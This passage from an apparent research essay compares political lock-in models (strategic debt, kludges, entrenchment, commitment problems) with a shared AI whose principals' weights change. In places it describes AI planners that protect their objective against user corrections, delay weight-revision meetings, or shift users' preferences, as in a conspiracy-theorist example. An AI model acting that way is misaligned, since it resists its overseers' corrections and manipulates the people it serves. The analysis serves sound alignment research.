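In a version of the model with no final term, the parties use inefficient policies mainly when they are moderately polarised. Parties with similar views would agree on when to repeal the tax anyway, and if their views were very far apart, L would defend even the quotas. The parties are also more likely to use inefficient policies when conditions are volatile, because R is then more likely to want a repeal soon.

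Austen-Smith and colleagues apply this to the United States, where Republicans blocked market-based climate policy under President Obama and the administration regulated power plants directly instead. They suggest that some Republicans may have expected direct regulation to be easier to repeal, and quote a conservative commentator who called a carbon tax "a one-way door". This explanation is plausible, but the episode is weak evidence for the model because many Republicans oppose new taxes of any kind.

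Inefficient policies can also be harder to repeal. Austen-Smith and colleagues mention a model by Baldursson and von der Fehr in which a party that cares less about the environment prefers quotas to taxes because quotas are essentially property rights, which a later government will struggle to tighten or remove. Quotas can therefore be easier or harder to repeal, depending largely on whether anyone owns them. Firms will fight to keep valuable permits, but few people will defend a general limit that wastes everybody's money. A party that expects a greener successor could weigh the extra cost of permits much as it would the extra cost of a bridge.

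### Burying rules under other rules

*The Politics of Kludges* (Kawai and Li, 2014) models policy as a stack of rules. Each rule leans left, leans right or is neutral, and the balance of left and right rules determines the policy's position. A party can add a rule to the top of the stack or remove the top one, but it can't remove one from the middle, because newer rules depend on older ones. The paper's example is the Alternative Minimum Tax, which the United States introduced in 1969. Many observers consider it needlessly complex, but so much of the later tax code depends on it that removing it would be difficult.

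Party L governs first, then permanently loses power to party R at a random time. Each party wants policy close to its own ideal and dislikes complexity, which is the number of rules in the stack. Removing a rule takes longer than adding one. Kawai and Li call a party zealous if it cares much more about position than about complexity, and moderate if it cares only slightly more.

A moderate R will remove L's rules before adding its own. If L is zealous, it prepares for this by adding enough left-leaning rules to reach its ideal, and then adds neutral rules whose only effect is to delay R.

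A rough calculation, which is not from the paper and ignores discounting, shows how many neutral rules L would want. Suppose L's ideal takes two left-leaning rules and R's takes two right-leaning ones, so the ideals are four steps apart. L minds each step three times as much as it minds an extra rule. L then wants to add neutral rules as long as their number stays below

12 − (average time L has left in office) / (average time R needs to remove a rule)

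where 12 is the four steps multiplied by three. If R needs three months per rule and L expects to last another six months, L wants nine neutral rules, which would hold R up for more than two years. L may well lose office before it has added them all. If L expects to last two years it wants only three, and if it expects to last three years it wants none, because it would have to live with the clutter itself.

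Neutral rules are useless against a zealous R, which adds right-leaning rules to whatever it finds. L may instead overshoot, moving policy further left than its own ideal so that R takes longer to reach R's ideal. L is worse off at first because policy is further left than it wants, better off while R is moving policy back, and worse off again in the end because the extra rules never go away. Overshooting therefore helps L only if L is likely to lose power soon and is patient enough to care about the middle stage, but not so patient that the last stage outweighs it.

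A moderate L facing a zealous R adds no rules. It knows that R would bury them under new ones instead of removing them, so they would only add complexity.

Speed matters too. If both parties can change rules quickly, L does not obstruct R, since R would dismantle the obstruction almost at once.

In *Political Kludges*, a later version, Kawai, Lang and Li (2017) replace the stack with a tangle, where deleting one rule also deletes others connected to it. A party therefore cannot remove only its opponent's rules. Patient parties still overshoot, but they can avoid this by settling on a compromise and returning to extremes if either side breaks it. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the model could also apply to open-source software. They raise the possibility of policymakers deliberately tangling their rules to obstruct rivals, but leave this for future research.

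### Staying in power instead

An incumbent can also do lasting damage to avoid being replaced. In *A Theory of Political Entrenchment*, Saint-Paul, Ticchi and Vindigni (2012) study a left-wing party that makes its own voters poorer.

The left-wing party in their model cares about the poor and the right-wing party cares about the rich, but both also enjoy being in office for its own sake. Voters elect a government, which sets taxes and can reduce what the poor will earn next term, for instance by neglecting schools. The public mood then shifts at random before a second election. The less the poor earn, the more they gain from redistribution, which only the left will provide, so making them poorer improves the left's chances of winning the second election.

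This benefits the party only if it values office highly. Suppose the policy makes the poor 5 worse off and raises the left's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the poor are 10 better off under the left than under the right. (These numbers are not from the paper.) The higher chance of winning gives the party an expected gain of 1 from helping the poor, plus a tenth of the value it places on office. The policy's harm to the poor is a loss of 5, so the party must value office at more than 40. The poor may foresee this and still vote for the left in the first election, because they want redistribution now.

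Saint-Paul and colleagues suggest that such a motive may help explain why President Clinton, a Democrat, backed a free-trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that low-skilled American workers had reason to fear. They accept that it was probably not the only reason. Free trade also brings general economic gains, and Republicans supported the agreement more strongly than Democrats did.

The motives for entrenchment and strategic lock-in respond differently to the risk of losing. An incumbent that will lose whatever it does has no reason to entrench itself, but it has the most reason to build a bridge that its successor would never pay for. Saint-Paul and colleagues argue that term limits can reduce entrenchment because they make future office less valuable to the current leader. But a term limit also makes the leader's departure certain, which strengthens the motive for lock-in if the next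 leader is likely to have different aims.

Some actions could serve either to win re-election or to constrain a successor. Callander and Raiha (2017) find that a government facing re-election may deliberately waste investment on projects that it never completes. Gersbach and colleagues explain that using up future budgets in that model can give the incumbent an electoral advantage. It would also constrain a successor if the incumbent lost, so an observer could not infer the motive from the spending alone.

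### Equivalent actions for a shared AI

None of these models is about AI. The pairings in the last column of this table are extrapolations from the models and do not come from the papers.

| Instrument | When it pays the incumbent | Action a shared AI could take |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | The successor would spend the money on things the incumbent values less | Spending a common reserve early |
| Durable project | The extra cost is less than the expected loss if the successor drops the programme | Building long-lived infrastructure where renting would be cheaper |
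| Fixed cost of reversal | The policy is mild enough that the successor will leave it alone | Signing a long contract with a large exit fee |
| Change that nobody can reverse | The incumbent loses less from it than from what the successor would otherwise do | Deleting data that the successor would use |
| Inefficient policy that is hard to repeal | Outsiders will defend it, and the protection is worth the waste | Selling outside firms long-term rights to a shared resource |
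| Inefficient policy that is easy to repeal | The incumbent can block a policy now but could not force its repeal later | Agreeing to a service only on an expensive monthly contract |
| Layers of rules | The successor would dismantle them before building its own, and dismantling is slow | Making systems depend on one another, so that replacing one means replacing several |

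## What changes when the incumbent acts through a shared AI

A governing party can build a bridge as soon as it has the votes, but a principal that shares an AI must rely on a system that also gives weight to its rivals. The AI may have its own reasons to build the bridge quickly or to wait, depending on why the weights change and whether it accounts for that change when it plans.

### Weights that follow the evidence

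Some changes in the principals' weights are part of the original agreement. Critch and Russell show that principals who disagree about the facts should want their agreement to include such a change. They study Pareto-optimal policies, where no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off, judged by each principal's own initial beliefs.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so they both prefer this policy.

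No fixed weights produce it. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below 1/3, Bob always gets it, and in between the robot always cuts it in half. To reach 27 each, the weights have to depend on what the robot sees. Critch and Russell prove that in any Pareto-optimal policy the weights follow this rule:

weight of principal i now ∝ starting weight of i × probability that i's beliefs gave to everything the AI has observed

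If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. The robot must also use each principal's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that principal. If the principals agree about the facts, they always assign equal probabilities to what happens, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Harsanyi's theorem covers this case.

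The rule works like a bet that both sides expect to win. Alice thinks her weight has a 90% chance of rising to 0.9 and a 10% chance of falling to 0.1, so on average she expects 0.82. Bob expects the same for himself. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that no principal expects its own weight to fall on average. A government facing an election, by contrast, can read the polls and agree with everyone else that it will lose.

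The robot has no reason of its own to bind its later self, because its weights change while its objective stays the same. Critch and Russell's proof treats the robot as if somebody had flipped a hidden coin at the start, with the starting weights as the odds. The coin decides whether Alice or Bob is right about both the world and what the robot should do. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed. Critch (2017) calls the coin a fiction in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, but it makes the mathematics easy to follow. The robot will have the same goal and more information tomorrow, so it does best to leave the decision open today.

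Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake, a grid on which an agent can slip. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed it would never slip. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it would slip on one move in five. On a lake with no slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight clean moves. The first principal had been certain of those eight moves and the second had given them a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of their weights shifted by a factor of about six in the first principal's favour. On a slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had given a slip zero probability, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover.

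Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each step. On the lake with no slipping, the second principal's estimate held up until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They warn that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. But it may be too late for that principal to lock anything in, because it has little weight left by the time it sees the loss coming.

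Some economists would reject the bet itself. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, point out that when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They would count a policy as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify all their preferences. The cake policy fails this test because Alice's preference makes sense only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob's only if it is below 1/3. Whatever the colour, the bet yields 30 in total and cutting the cake in half yields 40.

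Principals can also plan a change of weights that doesn't depend on evidence, such as taking turns. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, describe an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. They suggest scoring its whole record, including how each friend was doing after every ten dinners. An assistant with this objective has to remember who has had a turn and may have to plan ahead to satisfy the others. It has no reason to use up the budget on sushi before the friend who likes pizza gets to choose.

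### Changes that the plan does not include

Most ways a shared AI's weights might change are less convenient. For example, if the members of a cooperative vote for new weights every spring, the AI plans with one objective and then receives another.

A designer could prevent this by making the AI always follow its first plan, but that would give the first set of weights permanent control. Pitis describes it as a known result that, under mild conditions, a plan that never contradicts itself makes the preferences of the first period decisive for all time. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) reports a similar finding by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv for people who share a stream of consumption but differ in patience. If the group's collective preferences respect Pareto optimality, either one person dictates them or they are time-inconsistent.

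There is an exception if the weights change at the right speed. In the hotel example, Alice values a dollar next year about twice as much as Bob does. If her weight relative to Bob's doubled every year, each new calculation would give the original plan again, and the hotel would expand on schedule. Bob would be unlikely to sign such an agreement, since his influence would shrink towards zero.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers a person who is deciding how to spend a fixed stock of wealth and whose objectives will unavoidably change. They typically become a spendthrift if they do not realise that they will later change their plan. A person who foresees the change can remove the later options in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

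### How the two kinds of planner work

Both of the AI planners that Everitt and colleagues describe judge the whole future by the objective they have now. At time k, each maximises the total of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over all later times t

where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t, Θₖ is the planner's objective at time k, and R is the reward which that objective gives to the state. They differ only in how they predict Sₜ: the foreseeing planner assumes that later actions will suit Θₖ₊₁, Θₖ₊₂ and so on, and the non-foreseeing planner assumes that they will all suit Θₖ.

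In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent's objective is set by two switches, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each is set to +1 or −1, the reward for every item of that kind in the goal area. Passing the user sets both switches correctly, but the agent can also flip a switch itself by standing on it. An ordinary learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, sets both switches to +1 and then collects everything.

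An agent that judges the future by its current objective has no such incentive, since flipping the diamond switch would gain it nothing when it currently counts only rocks as good. So neither planner touches the switches, and they differ only in whether they avoid the user. The non-foreseeing planner does not avoid the user, so it can waste effort pushing rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out after the correction.

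Everitt and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, a foreseeing planner can gain from influencing its future objective only by preserving it. They also prove, using only two of those assumptions, that a non-foreseeing planner has nothing to gain by influencing its future objective. The right-hand column of the table applies the assumptions to a shared AI, which the paper does not do.

| Assumption | Which planner's claim needs it | How it could fail for a shared AI |
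|---|---|---|
| The objective affects the world only through the AI's actions | Both | Birch stops paying its share of the running costs when its weight falls |
| The objective gives the AI no information about how the world will develop | Foreseeing only | The other partners cut a firm's weight because they know it is nearly bankrupt |
| The objective is about the state of the world, and not about future objectives | Both | Ash values having a say for its own sake |

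The first assumption seems likely to fail whenever the principals can see the weights. If Birch would stop paying when its weight fell, even a non-foreseeing planner has a reason to keep that weight up, because it needs Birch's money for its current plans. It might, for example, delay the meeting where the partners revise the weights.

Both claims are about influencing the weights, so neither rules out binding a successor through the state it inherits, as the foreseeing planner does when it builds Ash's warehouse.

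Some earlier research treated foresight as a safeguard. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded that an agent able to rewrite itself is harmless only if it anticipates the effects of doing so and judges them by its current goals. They were concerned that an agent might damage its own goals. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its objective with one that every outcome satisfies. A planner with foresight protects its objective from such accidents, but also from corrections its users want to make. The same tradeoff applies to a shared AI. If Birch's engineers try to change the weights without Ash's consent, a planner without foresight would do nothing to stop them.

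A developer's choice of training method may also determine which kind of planner the AI becomes, even if the developer didn't intend it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions somebody may override, which is close to the situation of an AI whose later self will depart from its plan. Q-learning, a standard training method, scores each action as if the best available action will follow it. An agent trained this way ends up ignoring the overrides, even if they happen throughout its training. Evolution strategies try out many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they produce agents that take overrides into account and may learn to avoid them. A third method, Sarsa, scores an action using the action that comes next, so the result depends on whether the developer uses the next action the agent chose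 or the one that actually happened.

These results are for fairly simple learning algorithms. An AI based on a language model might foresee a change just from reading the principals' agreement, however its developer trained it.

### One hundred units

The next example, which is not from any of these papers, combines shifting weights with the two kinds of planner. A shared AI holds 100 units of a resource such as computing time. Each unit it commits now to A's project gives A a payoff of 1. Each unit it leaves uncommitted will give a payoff of 1.2 next year to whichever principal receives it. A's weight is 0.7 now and will be 0.3 next year, while B's will rise from 0.3 to 0.7.

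The choice for each unit is the same as for Ash's warehouse, on a smaller scale. The foreseeing planner commits everything because committing now yields 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 per unit, while waiting yields 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. The non-foreseeing planner waits because it expects waiting to yield 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84.

| | Value of leaving a unit open, by today's weights | What the AI does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
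| Foreseeing planner | 0.36 | Commits all 100 units | 100 | 0 |
| Non-foreseeing planner | 0.84 | Leaves all 100 units open | 0 | 120 |
| Either planner, if A's weight stayed at 0.7 | 0.84 | Leaves all 100 units open | 120 | 0 |

The planner who foresees the change produces 20 fewer units of total value than waiting would. Failing to foresee a change in aims harms Strotz's spender, but here it leads to the larger total, because the later aims belong to another principal whose interests also count.

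If the shift has only a probability q of happening, the thresholds are also the same as for the warehouse. The planner who foresees the shift commits when q is above 29%, and A would rather commit when q is above 17%.

The AI's threshold depends on how dominant A is. If A's weight is w now and an open unit yields g next year, a foreseeing planner commits when

q > w·(g − 1) / [g·(2w − 1)]

| A's weight now | Chance of a shift above which the AI commits |
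|---|---|
| 0.55 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 1 | 17% |

A foreseeing AI that gives its principals nearly equal weights therefore has little motive for lock-in. If A's weight is below about 0.545, the AI locks nothing in, even when the shift is certain. As A's weight approaches 1, the AI's threshold approaches A's own, and the AI behaves increasingly like a government that cares only about its own supporters.

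In this example the AI commits everything or nothing because each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that each principal's utility is the logarithm of what it receives, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. When the shift is certain, the foreseeing planner commits 70 units to A and leaves 30 open, which become 36 for B. If A's weight had been secure, the AI would have waited and divided the 120 into 84 for A and 36 for B. B gets 36 either way, so A bears the whole loss of 14. Committing up to about 34 units would be pointless, because next year's AI would give A correspondingly less of the rest.

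Logarithmic utility removed the incumbent's reason to borrow in the strategic debt case when both parties valued both goods, but it does not remove the reason to commit here, because a committed unit still belongs to A after the weights change. In that respect, the unit is like the bridge in the ferry example.

Ignoring the shift can also waste more than foreseeing it. Suppose A has a better project that needs 50 units now and 50 next year, yields 130, and is worthless if the AI abandons it halfway. The non-foreseeing planner starts it, because 0.7 × 130 = 91 beats the 84 it expects from waiting. Next year the weights flip, and finishing the project is worth 0.3 × 130 = 39, while giving the remaining units to B is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42. The AI abandons the project, and the 100 units produce only 60. A foreseeing planner would instead have committed everything to A's original project and produced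 100.

The results change again if the weights follow the evidence. Suppose A's weight is 0.7, A is 80% sure that demand will be high next year, and B is 80% sure that it will be low. Under Critch and Russell's rule, A's weight will be about 0.90 if demand is high and 0.37 if it is low, so the open units will go to whoever was right. Each principal expects 0.8 × 120 = 96 from waiting. Under the AI's starting weights, waiting is worth 96 and committing is worth 70, so even a planner that foresees everything will wait. A would still rather lock in a certain 100 because, although it expects its weight to rise on average, it sees a 20% risk of losing control.

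The AI could instead judge each year's results by that year's weights. It would then value 120 for B next year at 0.7 × 120 = 84, more than the 70 from committing now, so it would wait even though it foresees the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this objective can go wrong when a single user's preferences change. An AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, but every later step scores +100 by his new ones, so the AI keeps going. A shared AI with this objective could similarly gain by shifting weight to whichever principal is easiest to satisfy.

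Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for the opposite failure, in which an AI judges everything by the user's initial preferences and so holds the user to them. They compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

### What the design leaves untouched

A non-foreseeing planner has no motive of its own to commit the 100 units, and neither would an AI whose goal is built to accept updates, as in *Corrigibility Transformation*. But whatever the AI does, A's managers know when the weights will flip, and that A will get nothing if the AI waits until then.

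Replacing a foreseeing planner with a non-foreseeing one removes one cause of lock-in but can strengthen the other, A's motive to interfere. If the flip is certain, a foreseeing planner will commit the units unprompted, so A does not have to do anything. A non-foreseeing planner will not, so A gains the full 100 by getting it to commit.

A may not need to exaggerate much to interfere. The AI has to learn from A how much A values each outcome, and the non-foreseeing planner will commit if A reports that a unit committed now is worth slightly more than 1.2, an exaggeration of a little over 20%. Critch lists this kind of problem among the open questions for shared AI, noting that principals might misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions affect them, or overstate how well they could do on their own to get a higher starting weight.

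The AI could compare A's reports with A's earlier reports or with market prices, which would make large exaggerations risky. These comparisons would help less with a unique project whose value only A can estimate.

### Where the comparison with governments fails

The debt models explain well why A wants to commit early, but for three reasons they are less useful for judging how easily A can do so.

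A government that wants to borrow has to find lenders, and they will charge more if they doubt that its successors will repay. The interest rate is public, so voters and opposition parties can see roughly what the borrowing costs. Real governments face this check, although the models leave much of it out. An AI needs no lender to commit 100 units to A's project. The principals lose the 20 units they could have gained by waiting, but no public figure shows that loss, and B may not find out about it until next year, if at all.

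The difference is smaller when lock-in involves outsiders. If the AI signs a ten-year contract with a supplier, the supplier will consider whether next year's AI will honour it and set the price accordingly. Outsiders have no reason to consider this when the AI spends a reserve or deletes data.

An AI may also be able to enforce promises, unlike the governments in the debt models. Its designers could store some promises where a change of weights does not affect them. A could then agree to wait in return for part of the 120, if the two principals can agree on a price. A promise worth 105 to A would leave 15 for B, and both would do better than if the AI committed everything now.

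Enforceable promises could also make lock-in more complete. While A has a weight of 0.7, it could get the AI to promise that all the open units will go to A next year. A would then receive 120 instead of 100. No units would be wasted, but B would still get nothing, and it would have no say over the units that are open next year. Whether enforcement helps B therefore depends on whether the AI will make a promise at the request of one principal alone.

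Critch and Russell's cake policy depends on a promise too. Once Bob has seen that the cake is red, he would much rather have half of it, and the robot has to refuse. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts will work only if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. If Bob can switch the robot off, he can back out of the bargain.

An incumbent may be able to change the rule that updates the principals' weights. In the debt models, the incumbent cannot change its chance of re-election. Real governments sometimes can, but courts, opposition parties and election officials make this harder. A shared AI's weights may be a few numbers in a file, and the principal with the most influence may also employ the engineers who maintain it.

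A principal can also influence the weights without changing the file. Under a rule that rewards accurate beliefs, it can report more cautious beliefs than it holds. On the frozen lake, the first principal lost all its weight because it had assigned zero probability to a slip. If it had started with a weight of 0.5 and reported a 1% chance of one, it would have kept about 5% of the total weight afterwards, and could have regained more if later moves had favored its beliefs. A principal that helps choose the AI's tasks could steer the AI towards those it usually forecasts correctly.

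An incumbent that can keep its weight in this way would let the AI wait, as Ash would with a permanent weight of 0.7. An auditor who looked only for waste would therefore find none.

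## Why the principals may fail to bargain their way out

If A commits the 100 units of computing time now, the two principals together lose 20, so they have something to bargain over. B could promise A a share of next year's 120 units in return for waiting. A gains if its share is above 100, and B gains if A's share is below 120, because B otherwise gets nothing. If A receives 110, each principal gains 10.

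B can offer less if the weights might not change. If A has a 50% chance of keeping the upper hand, A expects 60 from waiting without a deal. A promise of 80 if the weights flip adds 40 on average, which matches the 100 from committing. If A's chance is 75%, a promise of 40 is enough.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will bargain away waste like this, whoever starts with the stronger legal rights. *The Political Coase Theorem* examines the political version of this idea, that people who can bargain freely should agree on efficient policies however power is distributed among them. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that politics has no such theorem, because no outside body is strong enough to hold people in power to a contract about how they will use that power.

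### B's promise

Suppose B promises A 110, and A agrees to wait. Next year B has the larger weight, so the AI gives B all 120 by default. B can therefore break its promise by not intervening.

Political scientists know this problem from the study of war. War is destructive, so there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows how two states can fail to reach one even if they agree about who would win.

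Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year. Both value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, which makes the whole future worth 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only 40% from next year on. The winner takes everything, and each side loses 1 by fighting. War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rising one. A permanent 60–40 split would give them 6 and 4, so both prefer that to war.

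But the rising state will not stick to the split. From next year, war would be worth only 3 to the declining state, so the rising state can offer it 0.3 a year and expect it to accept. Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, the declining state gets only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. It can get 5 by attacking now, so it attacks.

In Fearon's model the declining state attacks whenever

δ·p₂ − p₁ > c·(1 − δ)²

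where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is what war costs the declining state, and δ is how much both value next year compared with this one. In the example, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.01.

Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack. The same is true of A, since B has no plans to take anything A already has.

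Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He thinks the German leaders' fear probably did not cause the war by itself, but made them much more willing to risk one.

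### How big a shift is too big

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds one condition behind preventive wars, coups, long civil wars and parties that lock in their policies. Bargaining must fail if

δ·M(rising side, next period) − M(rising side, now) > V − [M(rising side, now) + M(declining side, now)]

where M is what a side can secure for itself without any agreement, and V is the total value of what they are dividing. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus, meaning how much the two sides would save by agreeing.

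In the 100-unit example, ignoring discounting, B can secure nothing now and 120 next year, while A can secure 100 now. The shift of 120 far exceeds the surplus of 20. A deal would hold only if B could take no more than 20 next year, perhaps because a rule guaranteed A a minimum share.

Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* includes both founding models of strategic debt in the same family of commitment problems. In those models, the party in power wastes resources to change what its successor will choose, rather than who the successor will be.

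Since the condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period, a slow shift may do no harm. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, a state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points before patient states are sure to fight. In a shared AI, however, changing the weights gradually can still cause a sudden shift in what each principal gets. If A's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in steps of 0.01, nearly all of the steps make no difference to who gets the open units, but the step that takes A's weight below half gives them all to B.

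Powell describes a similar jump in disputes over land. Two states can trade territory piece by piece without fighting if each piece changes the military balance only slightly, but giving up a mountain pass might change it all at once. Changing the weights gradually does help if each principal's utility is logarithmic, because the AI then divides the units in proportion to the weights.

Powell doubts that such large, sudden shifts are realistic in war, because a state that is falling behind can spend more on weapons. Powell finds them easier to explain in legislatures, where a few seats can turn a minority into a majority. A shared AI that gives everything to the principal with the larger weight is more like a legislature in this respect.

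### Paying now, or gaining less

B could pay A today instead of making a promise. If B has no money, it could borrow 100 against next year's 120, which is worthwhile if the interest rate is below 20%. Powell mentions that access to capital markets and outside aid could make such bargains easier. But the lender has to believe that B's weight will rise, and some of what A wants from a shared AI may be hard to replace with money.

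B could also settle for a smaller increase in its weight. Fearon points out that a rising state can benefit from giving up some of its new strength, because this makes other states less likely to attack it. In the old European practice of "compensation", for instance, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

This works well in the logarithmic version of the 100-unit example. If B's weight is going to rise to 0.7, a planner that foresees this commits 70 units to A beforehand, and B ends up with 36. If B's weight is only going to rise to 0.4, the planner waits, and next year the AI divides the 120 units into 72 for A and 48 for B. B gets 12 more units by accepting less influence, and A gets 2 more. This requires that B be unable to raise its weight again before the AI divides the units.

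Even if the AI would enforce a deal, A and B may fail to reach one when B does not know how much A expects to gain by committing. Suppose B thinks A's project is equally likely to be worth 60 or 110 to A. If B offers 110, A will accept and B will keep 10. If B offers 60, A will accept only half the time, but B will then keep 60, for an average of 30. B therefore offers 60, and half the time A turns it down and commits the units. Asking A doesn't help, because A would answer 110 in either case.

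Fearon treats this kind of bluffing as a separate cause of war. Powell thinks it explains long wars poorly. Both sides know each other well after a few years of fighting, yet a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more. A and B may get only one chance to bargain, so bluffing could matter more for them.

### Taking turns

So far B has had no reason to care what A thinks of it afterwards, but it would have one if A were likely to regain more influence over the AI than B.

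Suppose 100 new units arrive every year, and A and B take four-year turns holding the larger weight. Each has a reason to rush only in the last year of its turn, because in other years it will still be in charge when the open units become worth 120. They could agree that neither will ever rush. A would then give up 100 in the last year of its turn and get 120 five years later, when its next turn starts, from the units that B left open. Neither has to compensate the other. If either side rushes, the other does the same from then on.

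A will keep to this if it values 120 in five years more than 100 now, which means discounting the future by less than about 3.7% a year. The limit is 9.5% with one-year turns and 1.7% with ten-year turns. Using a much more general model, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2009) also conclude in *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* that efficient compromises are easier to sustain when power changes hands often, contrary to the common idea that a stable ruling group causes fewer distortions.

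Even a perfectly patient A will rush if its chance of ever regaining the upper hand is below 5/6, because 120 × 5/6 is only 100. De Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* uses repeated games to study when parties protect their policies from successors and when they dismantle each other's. As Powell summarises the model, a party that rarely wins will lock in a rigid policy while in office, even though it would rather keep the freedom to adapt.

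Economists have found that restraint is possible in several settings like this. In *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System as a Repeated Game*, Alesina studies two parties that disagree about inflation and unemployment. If each party follows its own preferences in office, the economy swings with every change of government, but parties that care about their reputations can reduce the swings.

In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul model two parties that must divide a fixed amount in every period. The party in power can take as much as it wants, and the parties' strength changes at random. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the ruling party's share under an efficient compromise depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger since it last came to power. Two parties with identical strength today may therefore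 be due different shares. To carry out such a compromise, an AI would need a record of the principals' past weights as well as their current ones.

Dixit and his co-authors also find that requiring a supermajority can lead to less compromise, even though such rules are meant to restrain whoever is in power. A possible reason is that protecting the weaker side also makes a breakdown less painful, which weakens the fear that keeps both sides moderate.

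Repeated interaction does not help the two gunslingers in Fearon's example keep the peace. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to live in the same town, neither can safely trust the other even once, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Two principals would be in the same situation if either could use its turn to remove the other from the agreement for good.

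The threat to rush forever after one betrayal is also a bit doubtful, because A and B would both do better by forgiving it and going back to their agreement. If they expect to forgive, whoever betrays first loses little by it.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, finds a form of restraint that avoids this difficulty. Two players divide one unit each period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to demanding between half the unit and all of it. If their demands add up to more than one, both get nothing that period. If both stay flexible, they repeat their last division without conflict.

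If today's division had no effect on later ones, neither player would commit to less than the whole unit. But when each division sets a precedent, patient players with a low cost of commitment can both demand half almost all the time. They still have to demand everything occasionally, because otherwise one of them would stay flexible to save the cost of committing, and the other would take advantage. They never waste much, so they would gain very little by renegotiating.

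This is encouraging, but Pei proves only that such an equilibrium exists, and players might not find it. More importantly, neither player in the model is about to become stronger, whereas A's difficulty is that B will soon be able to ignore the precedent.

More patience doesn't always help either. *On Dynamic Compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2009) studies legislators who start each round from the division they agreed on in the last one. Compromise survives only if the legislators are neither too impatient nor too patient, but the range of patience that sustains it is wider in larger legislatures. This suggests that an AI with many principals might not be harder to share than one with two.

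### Dealing before anyone knows who will lead

In *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power*, the parties always compromise if the next election is far enough away, and long delays occur only when it is close.

A and B would also have found it easier to make a deal before they knew which of them would lead first. With an even chance of being A, each would expect 50 if A rushes and 60 if A waits. Both would sign an agreement never to rush, but A would want to get out of it once they knew the weights.

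Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar argument about great powers. In its example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning a lead big enough to take almost all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

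Forethought assumes that both sides care about the logarithm of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. Each side therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The deal offers 5,000, fifty times as much. Unlike Critch and Russell's bets, the deal does not require the two sides to disagree about the odds.

The gains shrink as it becomes clearer who will win. The first row of the table is Forethought's example, and the other rows repeat the calculation for different odds.

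| Stronger side's chance of winning | Guaranteed units it values as much as the gamble | The same for the weaker side | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
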